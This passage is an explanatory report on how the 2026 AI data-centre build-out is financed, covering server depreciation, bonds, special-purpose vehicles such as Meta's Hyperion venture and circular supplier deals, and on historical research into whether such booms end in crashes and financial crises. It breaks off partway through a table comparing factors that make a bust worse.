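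Meta has more to prove because it has no large cloud business and must earn the money from its own products. It has said that its AI agent, Muse, takes a great deal of computing to run. It expects Muse to become more than ten times as efficient over the next year, which should make it profitable once revenue reaches scale. But if Muse needs a tenth of the computing per user, Meta will need far more use of it to keep all its new servers busy. Telecoms companies had a similar problem when better equipment multiplied the capacity of each strand of fibre.

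### How long do chips keep earning?

When a company buys a server, it pays at once but spreads the cost over the server's expected life in its accounts, as depreciation. Lair (2026) points out in *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* that profits therefore look healthy early in a boom, and the cost reduces them later.

The assumed lifetime of servers has a large effect on reported profit. If Alphabet spends $130 billion on servers and network equipment in 2026 (65% of $200 billion), depreciation is about $22 billion a year over six years or $43 billion a year over three. The difference, from one year's purchases alone, is about a sixth of its 2025 profit of $132 billion. WorldCom broke the rules by treating running costs as long-lived assets, whereas servers are long-lived assets and the dispute is about how long they last.

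Companies disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. In the same month Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that AI chips last only two or three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

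The rental market has so far supported longer useful lives for AI chips. CoreWeave, which rents out such chips, reported in late 2025 that customers had booked all its chips of a type Nvidia launched in 2020. When a contract for chips from 2022 ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at about 95% of the original price.

The Bank of England called the evidence mixed in July, because shortages were keeping old chips in demand but rapid improvements could make them obsolete sooner. The rental figures don't show how long old chips will stay in demand once supply catches up, because they come from a period of shortage. In the telecoms bust, the price of network capacity collapsed once supply caught up. If the same happened with chips, older ones that use more electricity for the same work would lose customers first.

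### From cash flow to bonds

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for nearly all of the AI build-out from their own income. Free cash flow is the money left from a company's operations after its capital spending. For the four largest spenders, it fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and the cost of building up stocks of its own AI chips for sale.

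Oracle's free cash flow turned negative before the others' did, and the company expects it to be positive again in 2028. Until then, it plans to use supplier financing and advance payments from customers to reduce its upfront spending on each project.

Bonds fill much of the funding gap. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The six largest American banks together usually issue $150–170 billion of comparable debt a year.

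*继谷歌财报引发抛售潮后，亚马逊、Meta与微软本周将面临投资者的审慎评估* (李, 2026) reports that Alphabet's long-term debt rose 111% in the first half of 2026, to $98 billion, and that Amazon's rose 81% in the first quarter. Alphabet also raised almost $85 billion by selling new shares in the second quarter. Shareholders cannot demand their money back, so selling shares is the safest form of outside finance for the rest of the economy.

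Riskier companies are also borrowing for the build-out. By mid-2026, AI companies had issued 41% of that year's new American high-yield bonds, which are bonds from companies with weaker credit ratings. This figure excludes bonds that replaced old debt. At the end of 2025, AI companies made up only 1% of a leading index of high-yield bonds, but their share of new bonds suggests that their debt will not stay small.

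### Special-purpose vehicles and private credit

A technology company can also get a data centre without borrowing in its own name. A separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, owns the site and borrows the money to build it, and the technology company signs a lease. The lenders rely on the rent for repayment. The debt often stays off the technology company's balance sheet, though the company must still pay the rent.

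Much of the money comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers rather than from banks or the public bond market. The Bank of England cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Long-term loans backed by rent from a rich company suit life insurers and pension funds because they have promised to pay people decades from now.

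The Bank warned in July that these structures can carry more debt for each asset and make it harder to tell who holds the risk. The debt's risk depends on contract terms, such as whether the tenant can leave early and what it owes if it does. The contracts for Meta's Hyperion data centre in rural Louisiana include both an early exit and a guarantee.

### Who would lose money on Hyperion?

In October 2025 Meta set up a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit and property investor. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The venture is building the Hyperion data centre at an expected cost of $27 billion, which covers the buildings, power supply and cooling. A similar site in Texas brings the total cost to about $41 billion, of which Meta's 20% share is about $8 billion. Meta will start leasing the Texas site in 2028 and Hyperion in 2029.

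A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor borrowed about $27 billion for Blue Owl's side of the venture by selling bonds that mature in 2049. The investment firm PIMCO bought about $18 billion of them. S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating. Meta in effect pays roughly a percentage point more interest than on its own long-term bonds, and in return it keeps the debt off its balance sheet and can leave after four years.

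Lenders would not normally finance a building until 2049 based only on a four-year lease, so Meta added a guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the site is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the venture the difference, up to a limit.

| Who | What they put in | When they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A 20% stake, rent and the guarantee | If AI earns too little, it still owes the rent; if it leaves, it may owe the guarantee |
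| Blue Owl's funds | Most of the ownership, with a thin layer of their own money beneath the bonds | If Meta leaves and its payment does not cover the fall in value |
| PIMCO and other bondholders | About $27bn of loans | If Meta cannot pay, or if losses exceed both the guarantee and the owners' money |
| Savers, pension funds and insurers | The money that PIMCO and others manage | If their bonds lose value or default |

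If Meta left in 2033, the venture might still owe $25 billion while the rent from a new tenant made the site worth only $15 billion. Without a guarantee, the $10 billion loss would wipe out Blue Owl's funds and then fall on the bondholders. If Meta had guaranteed the full gap, its shareholders would bear the whole loss. A weak AI market would then hurt the lenders only if Meta were also in serious trouble, and Meta earned about $60 billion in 2025. This arrangement is safer than Jay Cooke's loans to the Northern Pacific, which had almost no income.

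In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's annual revenue at the time. To provide the computing, Oracle leases data centres from developers, mostly for 15 to 19 years. If OpenAI could not pay or did not renew, Oracle would still owe the rent. Oracle has a lower credit rating than the other hyperscalers and negative free cash flow, so lenders to its landlords have more reason to worry than lenders to Meta's landlords.

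### Debt that outlasts the chips

Like most long-term AI debt so far, Hyperion's bonds finance buildings. Lenders could still lose a lot on buildings, because a site that cannot power or cool the newest chips may become outdated. But chips lose value much faster, and JP Morgan estimates that companies may need over $2 trillion of funding for chips over the next five years.

Suppose a special-purpose vehicle buys $100 of chips with $80 of borrowed money. The table shows the case where the chips lose value evenly over their life and the vehicle repays the loan in equal instalments.

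| Years after purchase | Chips worth, if they last six years | Chips worth, if they last four years | Owed on a 15-year loan | Owed on a five-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $80 | $80 |
| 2 | $67 | $50 | $69 | $48 |
| 4 | $33 | $0 | $59 | $16 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 | $48 | $0 |

With the 15-year loan, the chips are worth less than the debt after two years, even on the longer estimate of their life, and the lender then depends completely on the tenant. With the five-year loan, the chips cover the debt unless they last only four years, and even then the shortfall is small.

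Short loans would solve most of the problem, but most bond investors prefer to lend for longer. The Bank of England thinks this may make it hard to raise enough money for chips. If investors do lend long-term, they may accept weaker protection to get the deals done, the kind of decline in loan quality that Minsky described.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Critics call some AI financing circular because the money comes back to the company that supplied it. In November 2025, for example, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. The investments could pay for at most half of that, so Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors.

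Lucent lent money to its customers, whereas Nvidia mostly buys shares in its customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $100 in a start-up, which spends it all on chips that cost $30 to make, roughly in line with Nvidia's profit margins. The chipmaker reports a profit of $70 and owns a stake worth $100. If the start-up fails, the stake is worthless and the chipmaker has lost the $30 it spent making the chips. In the earlier example of a Lucent-style loan, the supplier lost $56 on a $100 sale.

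The direct loss is therefore modest. The larger danger is that the sales made investors and suppliers expect more growth than independent customers would support. Lucent, too, lost far more from cancelled orders than from bad loans. In July the Bank of England warned that AI companies' revenue forecasts may reflect circular deals. It added that chipmakers, equipment suppliers and data-centre builders all depend on the spending decisions of the same five hyperscalers, so one shock could lower all their earnings at once.

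Circular deals can also raise the investor's reported profit. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 because its stake in Anthropic had become more valuable. Its profit after tax that quarter was about $21 billion. Accounting rules allow such gains, but Amazon cannot spend them unless it sells the shares, and they would reverse if Anthropic's value fell.

### How far do the big companies' profits protect lenders?

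Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft earned about $370 billion after tax in 2025 (using Microsoft's financial year, which ends in June). These profits are the best argument that the AI build-out differs from the fibre boom, when much of the money went to new phone companies that had never made a profit. The Bank of England notes that most hyperscalers have low debt and credit ratings of AA- or above. Alphabet could repay its $98 billion of long-term debt with less than a year's profit. *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) reports that the spending has also begun to produce returns.

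The commitments are much larger than the debt. Alphabet's commitments are about eight times its 2025 profit. It will pay them over many years and receive equipment, power and buildings in return, so the comparison overstates the strain. But if AI revenue disappointed, Alphabet could not cut its spending as quickly as when it bought equipment one year at a time.

Profits protect lenders better than they protect shareholders. People who bought shares in established British railways in 1845 or in Cisco in 2000 lost heavily, even though the companies survived and later grew. The companies most likely to default are smaller and weaker, such as the high-yield borrowers and AI start-ups, some of which have the hyperscalers as customers or investors. The hyperscalers have already committed to much of their future spending, but any cuts they did make would hurt these companies.

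### Could the losses reach the banks?

In its July report the Bank of England tested what would happen to Britain if investors lost faith in AI's profits. In its scenario, American shares fall 45% over six quarters, companies' borrowing costs rise 3.5 percentage points relative to government debt, and British GDP falls 2.2 percentage points. Higher borrowing costs cause about half of the fall in GDP and lower share prices about 36%. This fits Jordà and colleagues' finding that credit does more harm than share prices.

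The Bank judged that British banks could cope because they had already passed stress tests that were at least as severe. It also thought that a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten financial stability directly. But the scenario assumed that British and American government bond markets would keep working normally, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if they had not.

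The Bank of England was more worried by November. According to that month's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and stress in one market had become more likely to spread to others. The scale of AI borrowing may also be pushing up interest rates around the world. AI shares had swung sharply that autumn, and hedge funds had made some of the moves larger by cutting their borrowing, but little of the trouble had spread and the British financial system had held up.

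Banks are also exposed indirectly, because they lend to the investment funds that finance data centres. Some private credit funds sold to individual investors had already limited withdrawals by July, after unusually many people asked for their money back. These limits stop the kind of run that hit Danatbank in 1931, but they keep savers from getting their money and may frighten investors in similar funds.

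The test results for British banks are a poor guide to American banks and insurers, which are closer to most of the deals. A bank might lend to a data-centre developer, to a fund that holds the developer's bonds and to the company that rents the site. The Bank of England warned that financial firms may not know their full exposure to AI, because the money comes from so many sources and little is disclosed about some of the arrangements.

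## How often booms end in crashes, and whether AI shares are in a bubble

The debt behind the AI build-out becomes dangerous mainly if AI companies' earnings and share prices fall a long way. Economists have counted how often past steep rises in share prices ended in a crash, and how often a fall in share prices came with a financial crisis, which gives a rough idea of the odds.

### Forty American run-ups

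Greenwood and colleagues searched the monthly returns of 48 American industries between 1926 and 2014 for steep rises. An industry qualified if its shares had returned at least 100% in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To leave out recoveries from a slump, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They found 40 run-ups, and 21 were followed by a crash, defined as a fall of at least 40% in the industry's shares from a high within two years.

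| Two-year gain, both in total and above the market | Chance of a crash in the next two years, United States | Same, 31 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any period | 14% | 24% |
| 50% or more | 20% | 36% |
| 100% or more | 53% (21 of 40) | 50% (53 of 107) |
| 150% or more | 80% (12 of 15) | 67% (34 of 51) |

Yet the 40 industries together did no worse than the market over the following two years. The 21 that crashed lost an average of 42% and the 19 that did not gained an average of 46%, so the average across all 40 was roughly zero. Software companies passed the threshold in August 1978 and then more than doubled in two years. Healthcare gained 70% after passing it in April 1978 and another 124% after passing it again in April 1980.

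Fama's claim about average returns therefore holds only for run-ups of up to about 100%. After the 15 run-ups of 150% or more, shares lost an average of 13% over the next two years. Across all 40 run-ups, shares did no worse than the market, but both returned about zero. Short-term government debt returned about ten percentage points more.

Crashes are also hard to profit from because prices can keep rising for months first. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices peaked an average of six months after the run-up first qualified, having risen another 30%. Computer hardware qualified in March 1999, gained a further 113% over 17 months and then fell 68%. An investor who sold $100 of hardware shares short in March 1999 would have needed $213 to buy them back in August 2000. The shares were worth only $68 by March 2001, but most lenders would have closed the position long before the peak, and the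 investor would probably have gone broke.

The 21 crashes fall into about eight periods, with four in 1928–29 and five in 1999–2000, so the 40 run-ups are not independent and the exact crash rate of 53% is uncertain. The researchers allowed for this in their statistics and found much the same pattern abroad, although the foreign and American cases both include the internet boom. The finding that bigger run-ups crash more often is much firmer, since it appears in both sets of data.

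*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu and colleagues, *Marketing Science*, 2018) gives a longer but looser count. It tested for bubbles in the shares of companies that brought 51 major innovations to market between 1825 and 2000, and found them in 73% of cases. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when it attracted more public attention and when its value depended on other products being built around it. AI scores highly on all three. Shareholders who held from the start of the bubble to its end still beat the market on average. But the sample contains only innovations that turned out to be important, and a buyer in the middle of a boom doesn't know whether the technology will be one of them.

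### What set the crashes apart

Greenwood and colleagues then asked whether an investor could have told in advance which 21 booms would crash and which 19 would not. Crashes were more likely when an industry's shares had become more volatile, when most of the gain had come in the second of the two years, when shares in its younger companies had risen most and when more of its companies had issued new shares. The whole market also tended to be expensive relative to ten years of earnings before the crashes.

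Neither heavy trading nor sales growth distinguished the industries that crashed from those that did not. Almost all of the 40 industries had fast-growing sales, including those that crashed. So although the rapid growth of cloud revenue shows that there is a real business behind the rise in AI share prices, it is weaker evidence against a bubble than it looks.

None of the signs is precise. An investor who used new share issues as the signal would have picked out 13 of the 40 run-ups. Nine of those crashed, a higher rate than the 21 in 40 overall, but the signal would have missed the other 12 crashes. The study also tested 11 characteristics on only 40 cases, so some were bound to look useful by luck. Under the strictest correction for this, only the acceleration in prices still predicts American crashes.

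### When a bust comes with a financial crisis

A crash in one industry usually hurts other shares. In the two years after the 21 American run-ups that crashed, the whole market lost about 13%. To find out when the damage also breaks the banking system, Jordà and colleagues started from the recessions in their 17 countries rather than from bubbles.

They first dated every recession from the year in which output per person peaked. They called it a financial-crisis recession if a banking crisis occurred within two years before or after that peak, and an ordinary one otherwise. They then checked whether share or house prices had been in a bubble during the preceding expansion. The sample had 166 recessions, 46 of them with a financial crisis.

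| Bubble before the recession | Recessions with a financial crisis, 1870–2013 | Before the Second World War | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares nor houses | 15 of 85 (18%) | 13 of 59 (22%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Shares only | 13 of 47 (28%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| Houses only | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Both | 13 of 22 (59%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |

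Of the 47 recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone, 13 (about 28%) came with a financial crisis. The proportion was twice as high when house prices had also been in a bubble. Homes are the main asset of ordinary families and the main security for bank loans, so falling house prices hurt banks in a way that falling share prices usually do not.

Before the Second World War, six of the ten recessions that followed a share bubble came with a financial crisis, compared with seven of 37 afterwards. Deposit insurance and more active central banks probably explain part of the change. The prewar figure may exaggerate the danger, because the slump of the early 1930s hit many of the 17 countries studied at once and counts separately in each. When the researchers left out the years between 1909 and 1948, share bubbles appeared less harmful.

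Even the post-war gap between 19% after a share bubble and 8% without one could easily be chance, because it is based on nine crises.

### How much credit adds

Jordà and colleagues also examined how credit growth changes these odds, comparing bank lending during each expansion with the country's own average. The same amount of extra credit growth multiplied the odds of a financial crisis by about 2.3 if both shares and houses had been in a bubble, and by 1.7 if only houses had. After a bubble in shares alone, the multiplier was 1.2, too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect.

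They also measured how well these facts distinguish recessions with a financial crisis from those without. Given one recession of each kind, a coin toss would pick out the one with the crisis half the time. Knowing which countries they happened in raises the success rate to 61%, and adding credit growth raises it to 71%. Adding the type of bubble leaves it at 71%. Bubbles improve the rate only in the post-war years, from 76% to 82%. Over the long run, credit has been the more dependable predictor of crises.

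The size of the recession follows a similar pattern. The table compares output per person five years after a recession began with output per person when it began, after allowing for interest rates, inflation and other conditions.

| What came before the recession | 1870–2013 | Since 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble | +7.1% | +8.2% |
| Share bubble, slow credit growth | +4.7% | +7.3% |
| Share bubble, fast credit growth | +3.4% | +6.6% |
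| House bubble, slow credit growth | +3.1% | +3.9% |
| House bubble, fast credit growth | −1.5% | +0.6% |

Since 1948, share-price bubbles have lowered output per person by between one and two percentage points after five years, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. House-price bubbles with fast credit growth have lowered it by nearly eight points, or about five years of normal recovery. The study's main finding, that credit makes bubbles dangerous, therefore comes mostly from housing.

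Two features of the method limit its use for judging a boom in progress. It counts a price rise as a bubble only if a large fall follows, although the researchers report that dropping this condition changed little. It also compares prices with a trend fitted partly to data from later years, which an economist at the time would not have had. If prices collapse in 2001, the fitted trend for 1999 is lower than it would otherwise have been, and the 1999 price looks further above it.

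The study's measure of credit would also miss much of the borrowing behind the AI boom, because it counts loans from banks and similar lenders but not corporate bonds or private credit, which have supplied most of the AI debt so far. The measure could therefore show slow credit growth even if AI companies were borrowing heavily.

With those limits in mind, the two studies can be combined into a rough upper estimate. In the post-war record, 19% of recessions after share bubbles involved a financial crisis. If AI shares had a 53% chance of crashing, and every crash led to a recession, that would imply about a 10% chance of a financial crisis. The chance would be about 32% if house prices were in a bubble too. It is too pessimistic to assume that every crash leads to a recession, as 1987 showed. But the post-war record includes few booms in which so much lending went through funds and special-purpose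 vehicles, so the true figure could be higher.

### How expensive are the shares?

By the usual measures, American shares were very expensive before the autumn of 2026. Relative to average real earnings over the previous ten years, the S&P 500 had been more expensive only in 1999 and 2000, according to The Economist's *How to spot a bubble*. Relative to sales, it was over 60% more expensive than at the peak of the internet boom. The magazine says high valuations predict low returns over ten years fairly well but are useless for predicting returns over the next year.

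A company's price-to-sales ratio equals its price-to-earnings ratio multiplied by its profit margin. If the price-to-sales ratio is 60% above its 2000 peak and the price-to-earnings ratio is below its own peak, companies must be earning at least 60% more on each dollar of sales than they did in 2000. Shares are therefore reasonably priced only if today's margins last.

The research firm Capital Economics has used the term "earnings bubble" for the possibility that profits, rather than the multiple investors pay for them, have risen too far. AI spending can inflate profits for a while because a chipmaker books the whole sale at once, while its customers record the cost gradually as depreciation. Suppose customers buy $100 of chips a year, the chips cost $30 to make, and customers write them off over six years. The table leaves out what customers earn by using the chips.

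| Year | Chipmaker's profit | Customers' yearly charge for chips | Effect on combined profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70 | $17 | +$53 |
| 2 | $70 | $33 | +$37 |
| 3 | $70 | $50 | +$20 |
| 4, if orders stop | $0 | $50 | −$50 |

If orders continued at $100 a year, the effect would fade to almost nothing in the fourth year and then turn negative. Combined profits keep rising only if spending keeps growing or the chips bring in enough revenue to cover their cost. Because many of the buyers and sellers are in the same share index, the index can look fairly priced relative to current earnings even though part of those earnings is temporary. Averaging profits over ten years partly guards against this, which is one reason to take the ten-year measure more seriously than a ratio based on the latest year.

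The ten-year measure also has a weakness, because it includes profits from 2017, when these companies were far smaller and less profitable. If AI has permanently raised what they can earn, the measure overstates how expensive their shares are. Their current profits cannot show whether the increase is permanent, because they would be the same either way.

The market has also become concentrated in a few companies. At the end of 2025 the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the car maker Tesla) made up about a third of the S&P 500's value. A 45% fall in those seven would lower the index by about 15% even if every other share held steady. In 1929 utilities, the most expensive industry, made up only about 17% of the market, so a correction there would have cost ordinary shareholders less.

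### Looking for bubbles in the shape of prices

Some economists try to detect a bubble from the way prices move. Under the standard definition, buyers will pay for the bubble part of a price only if they expect it to grow as fast as their required return, so any bubble must compound. The price then rises faster the higher it gets, whereas in an ordinary market this month's change in price has little to do with how high the price already is.

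The test estimates this link between the level and the next change over many different stretches of time. It dates the start of the bubble to the month when the link first becomes too strong to be chance, and the end to the month when the link disappears. Economists call this date-stamping. Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, applied an early version to the internet boom and dated its start to mid-1995, more than a year before Greenspan's speech about irrational exuberance.

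The test's start date for the bubble is statistically reasonable but of little use to an investor. The Nasdaq was then at about 1,000, below its October 2002 low, so anyone who sold on that date never had the chance to buy back at a lower price.

For AI shares, the result depends on whether the test uses prices alone or prices relative to earnings. Nvidia's shares rose about ninefold in 2023 and 2024, which a test on prices alone would almost certainly flag as a bubble. But its yearly profit rose from $4.4 billion to $73 billion over roughly the same period, so its price-earnings ratio fell, and a test on that ratio would find no bubble. The second test is better in principle, since a rational buyer should pay more for a company whose profits have multiplied, but it would miss a bubble in the earnings themselves.

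Greenwood and colleagues' test has a similar timing problem. On a rough calculation from the largest companies' market values, American chip shares passed its 100% threshold in the first half of 2024. The two years in which the study looks for a crash therefore ended before the autumn of 2026, unless a second run-up has started a new two-year period. Otherwise, the test would count the 2024 run-up as a false alarm even if shares collapsed later.

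### A bubble index built from old magazines

On 25 November 2026 London Business School published a much more alarming estimate, a 97% chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026 (Grotteria and Othen, 2026, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*). The estimate comes from a study by economists at the school and at the University of Cambridge.

The study measures how worried financial journalists sound. The researchers used large language models to pick out, from about 796,000 articles in The Economist, some 468,000 that discussed financial markets substantially. They then used the models to score each of these for signs of speculation, as Wilkins (2026) describes in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The articles run from 1843 to 2013, and the researchers compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries,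 according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026). The bubbles include the railway mania of the 1840s and the housing boom before 2008.

CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) reports that journalists' articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time. Because journalists warn far too often, the researchers measured how far worry rose above its usual level instead of its absolute level. Marco Grotteria, one of the study's economists, calls the habit crying wolf and adds that "sometimes, the wolf does come". The index gave a probability of 94% before the internet crash.

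The 97% comes from one of three statistical models. The other two gave about 40%, according to the newsletter The Intellectualist (2026) in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*. It also points out that none of the figures is the chance of an imminent crash. Techkoll notes that even 40% is far above the historical average. So all three models show that the press is unusually alarmed, but they differ on what that implies. They probably differ because the September reading is close to the most extreme in the sample, and models that give similar results for ordinary months can diverge sharply when they have only one or two past cases to fit.

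There are reasons not to rely on the higher figure. Historians identified the 22 bubbles after prices had fallen, so the index may detect the kind of coverage any boom receives rather than what distinguishes a boom that will burst. The archive also ends in 2013, so the index has to be applied to later journalism, written when every business editor knows the story of the internet crash and refers to it freely.

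The index's past accuracy was good but not exceptional. CFi.CN reports that it caught 74% of bubble periods. Techkoll describes the 74% as a share of comparisons, which would make it closer to Jordà and colleagues' sorting test, where a coin toss scores 50%. The index also reduced errors by 11% in forecasting the Nasdaq's return over the next year, which would cut a typical miss of 25 percentage points to about 22.

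*Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019* (Quinn, Turner and Walker, 2025) builds a monthly measure of speculation from business reporting in The Times and finds four distinct epochs in more than two centuries. This suggests that newspapers record real changes in market mood. The finding is not evidence about AI, though, and epochs that last decades are little help in dating a crash.

### Companies start selling shares

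Owen Lamont, a fund manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, argued in January 2026 that there was no AI bubble. By November he put the chance of one at 70%, according to *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Lamont looks for four signs of a bubble: overpriced shares, a widespread belief that there is a bubble, new money flowing in, and companies issuing shares. In January the fourth was missing, because American companies were buying back far more of their own shares than they sold. Lamont treats executives as the investors who know most about what their companies are worth, and he reasoned that they would be selling shares if they thought them overpriced. In the year to 12 November 2026, American companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares.

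SpaceX, the rocket maker, accounted for most of that. It first sold shares to the public in June, and Lamont's method counts a new listing at its full market value, in this case $2.2 trillion, no matter how few of its shares the public bought. Without SpaceX, the net figure is $192 billion. The Magnificent Seven issued a net $276 billion, so all other companies together bought back about $84 billion more than they issued. In 1999 and 2021, by contrast, hundreds of companies rushed to sell shares.

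The total comes to 3.1% of the market's value, below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. Without SpaceX it would be about a quarter of 1%, which is a change from the net buybacks of the previous two years but not a large amount of new shares. It is also unclear whether companies are selling because they think their shares are overpriced. Meta plans to raise nearly $98 billion to pay for AI, and a company that needs money for data centres would sell shares whether or not it thought them overpriced. Lamont told the magazine he was not sure which explanation was right and that it could be both.

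Greenwood and colleagues' measure of new issues suits this question better because it counts the companies in an industry that increased their shares by at least 5%, not the dollars they raised. Alphabet's sale of almost $85 billion in shares would not count, because the company is worth trillions. A boom dominated by a few giant companies can therefore score low on this measure even when they raise enormous sums.

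Lamont's case that shares are too expensive also rests on long-term interest rates after inflation, which rose by about one percentage point during 2026. Suppose a share pays $4 a year, investors expect that payment to grow 3% a year forever, and they want a return of 6%. The share is worth $4 ÷ (6% − 3%), or $133. If safe investments now pay one point more and investors want 7%, the share is worth $100, a quarter less. Prices that were defensible in January could therefore be too high by November, even without bad news about the companies. Lamont still describes the market as possibly overvalued but "not absurdly overvalued".

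He has said he would be certain after events such as a wave of smaller companies listing at about five a week, as in 2021, or a successful public offering by Anthropic. Anthropic had not yet gone public when he spoke on 18 November.

Anthropic needs money for the computing it has promised to buy, so the offering matters for the build-out as well as for judging whether AI shares are in a bubble. Lamont would take a successful offering as proof that the public will still pay high prices for AI. A failed offering would weaken his case for a bubble, but it would also make it harder for Anthropic to keep its promises to its suppliers.

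### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Share prices began to fall before the offering could test the market. On 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about how companies were financing AI and what they would earn from it, and to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors thought might slow data-centre construction.

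Chip shares fell the most. The main index of American chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. In late November, Nvidia was about 48% below its peak, according to CFi.CN.

Professional investors were selling too. Bank of America asks fund managers each month whether they hold more or fewer technology shares than their benchmark. The percentage holding more exceeded the percentage holding fewer by 37 points in October and 12 points in November. Lichtenberg reports that this was the largest one-month drop since June 2006. In the same survey, 34% of managers named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026).

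None of these falls yet meets the definitions of a crash that researchers use. Nvidia has fallen far enough to meet Greenwood and colleagues' standard, but that standard applies to industries, and chipmakers as a group would have to fall much further. The Nasdaq would have to drop to about 16,600 to qualify. A 12% fall is also a poor predictor of what comes next. The Dow had lost about as much by 18 October 1929, ten days before the worst of the crash. But the Nasdaq lost about a third of its value in 2022, and the United States had neither a recession nor a financial crisis that year or the next.

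The Nasdaq closed at 24,187 on 4 December, Xinhua reported, almost exactly where it had been a month earlier.

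## What historians and economists conclude about AI from past booms

Most of the historians and economists who compare AI with earlier booms think investors have gone too far, though few expect the technology to fail. Tech Brew interviewed three specialists in business and technology history in September 2025, and all three called AI a bubble. The main disagreements are about how much damage a bust would do and whether AI's fast-growing revenue could prevent one.

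### Ahamed and the race to be the winner

Ahamed considers the American railway boom of the early 1870s the closest parallel to the AI build-out, partly because of competition. He argues that technology companies may know that together they are building too much, but each keeps spending because it expects large rewards for winning.

Suppose five companies can each spend $100 billion to compete for a market worth $300 billion to a single winner. If each puts its own chance of winning at 40%, it expects a return of $120 billion, so all five invest. Together they spend $500 billion on a $300 billion prize, because their estimated chances add up to 200%. Accurate estimates may not prevent this. A company that correctly puts its chance at 20% can expect to lose $40 billion by investing, but if staying out would cost it $50 billion of its existing business, it will invest anyway.

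The fibre companies of the 1990s each planned to be the main supplier on their routes, while British railways in the 1840s promoted lines to protect their territory. The investor Paul Kedrosky sees the same pattern in AI, he told the journalist Derek Thompson in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026). He says railway promoters expected to buy up their rivals after a shake-out, and he hears similar thinking in a prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that one to three companies will be left at the end. He also says railways eventually abandoned roughly half of the track they had laid in the peak years.

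Ahamed's other reason is the growing need for outside money. At the end of 2025, he writes, people expected the build-out to be easy to fund from big companies' profits, share sales and Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds. By June 2026 spending plans had risen so far that even the largest companies were borrowing. War in the Middle East had also pushed up long-term borrowing costs and threatened funding from the region, much as the Franco-Prussian War had hurt Jay Cooke's bond sales in Europe.

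The comparison with Cooke fits AI start-ups better than the largest companies. Cooke could not sell most of his bonds, whereas Alphabet raised almost $85 billion by selling new shares in the quarter when Ahamed was writing. But OpenAI's average annual commitment to Oracle is several times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so OpenAI must either grow enormously or keep finding investors. Ahamed thinks one of the start-ups could run out of money before it meets its goals, which could shake investors' confidence as Cooke's failure did.

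The crisis of 1873 also involved more than railways. *The year the bubble burst* (Edwards, 2026), a review of Ahamed's book *1873*, describes how gold discoveries and French reparations to Germany had filled banks with money. Lenders financed land speculation in Germany and Austria and lavish spending by the rulers of Egypt and Turkey, so they already held many bad loans when the railway boom collapsed. Edwards doubts Ahamed's larger claim that 1873 made the modern world but accepts that the book has a message for today.

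The comparison is weaker on size. A Brookings Institution paper projects that the AI build-out will take a larger share of the economy than the railway mania did, according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*. The build-out is still smaller, with the four largest spenders' share of GDP at about half the railways' peak.

### How much damage could a bust do?

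The Economist judges the likely damage by four factors. The first, the spark, comes from Quinn and Turner, but the overall ranking is The Economist's own.

| Factor | Milder cases | Worse cases | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sparked the boom | New technology (the internet) | Government policy (Japan in the 1980s) | Technology, with growing government support |
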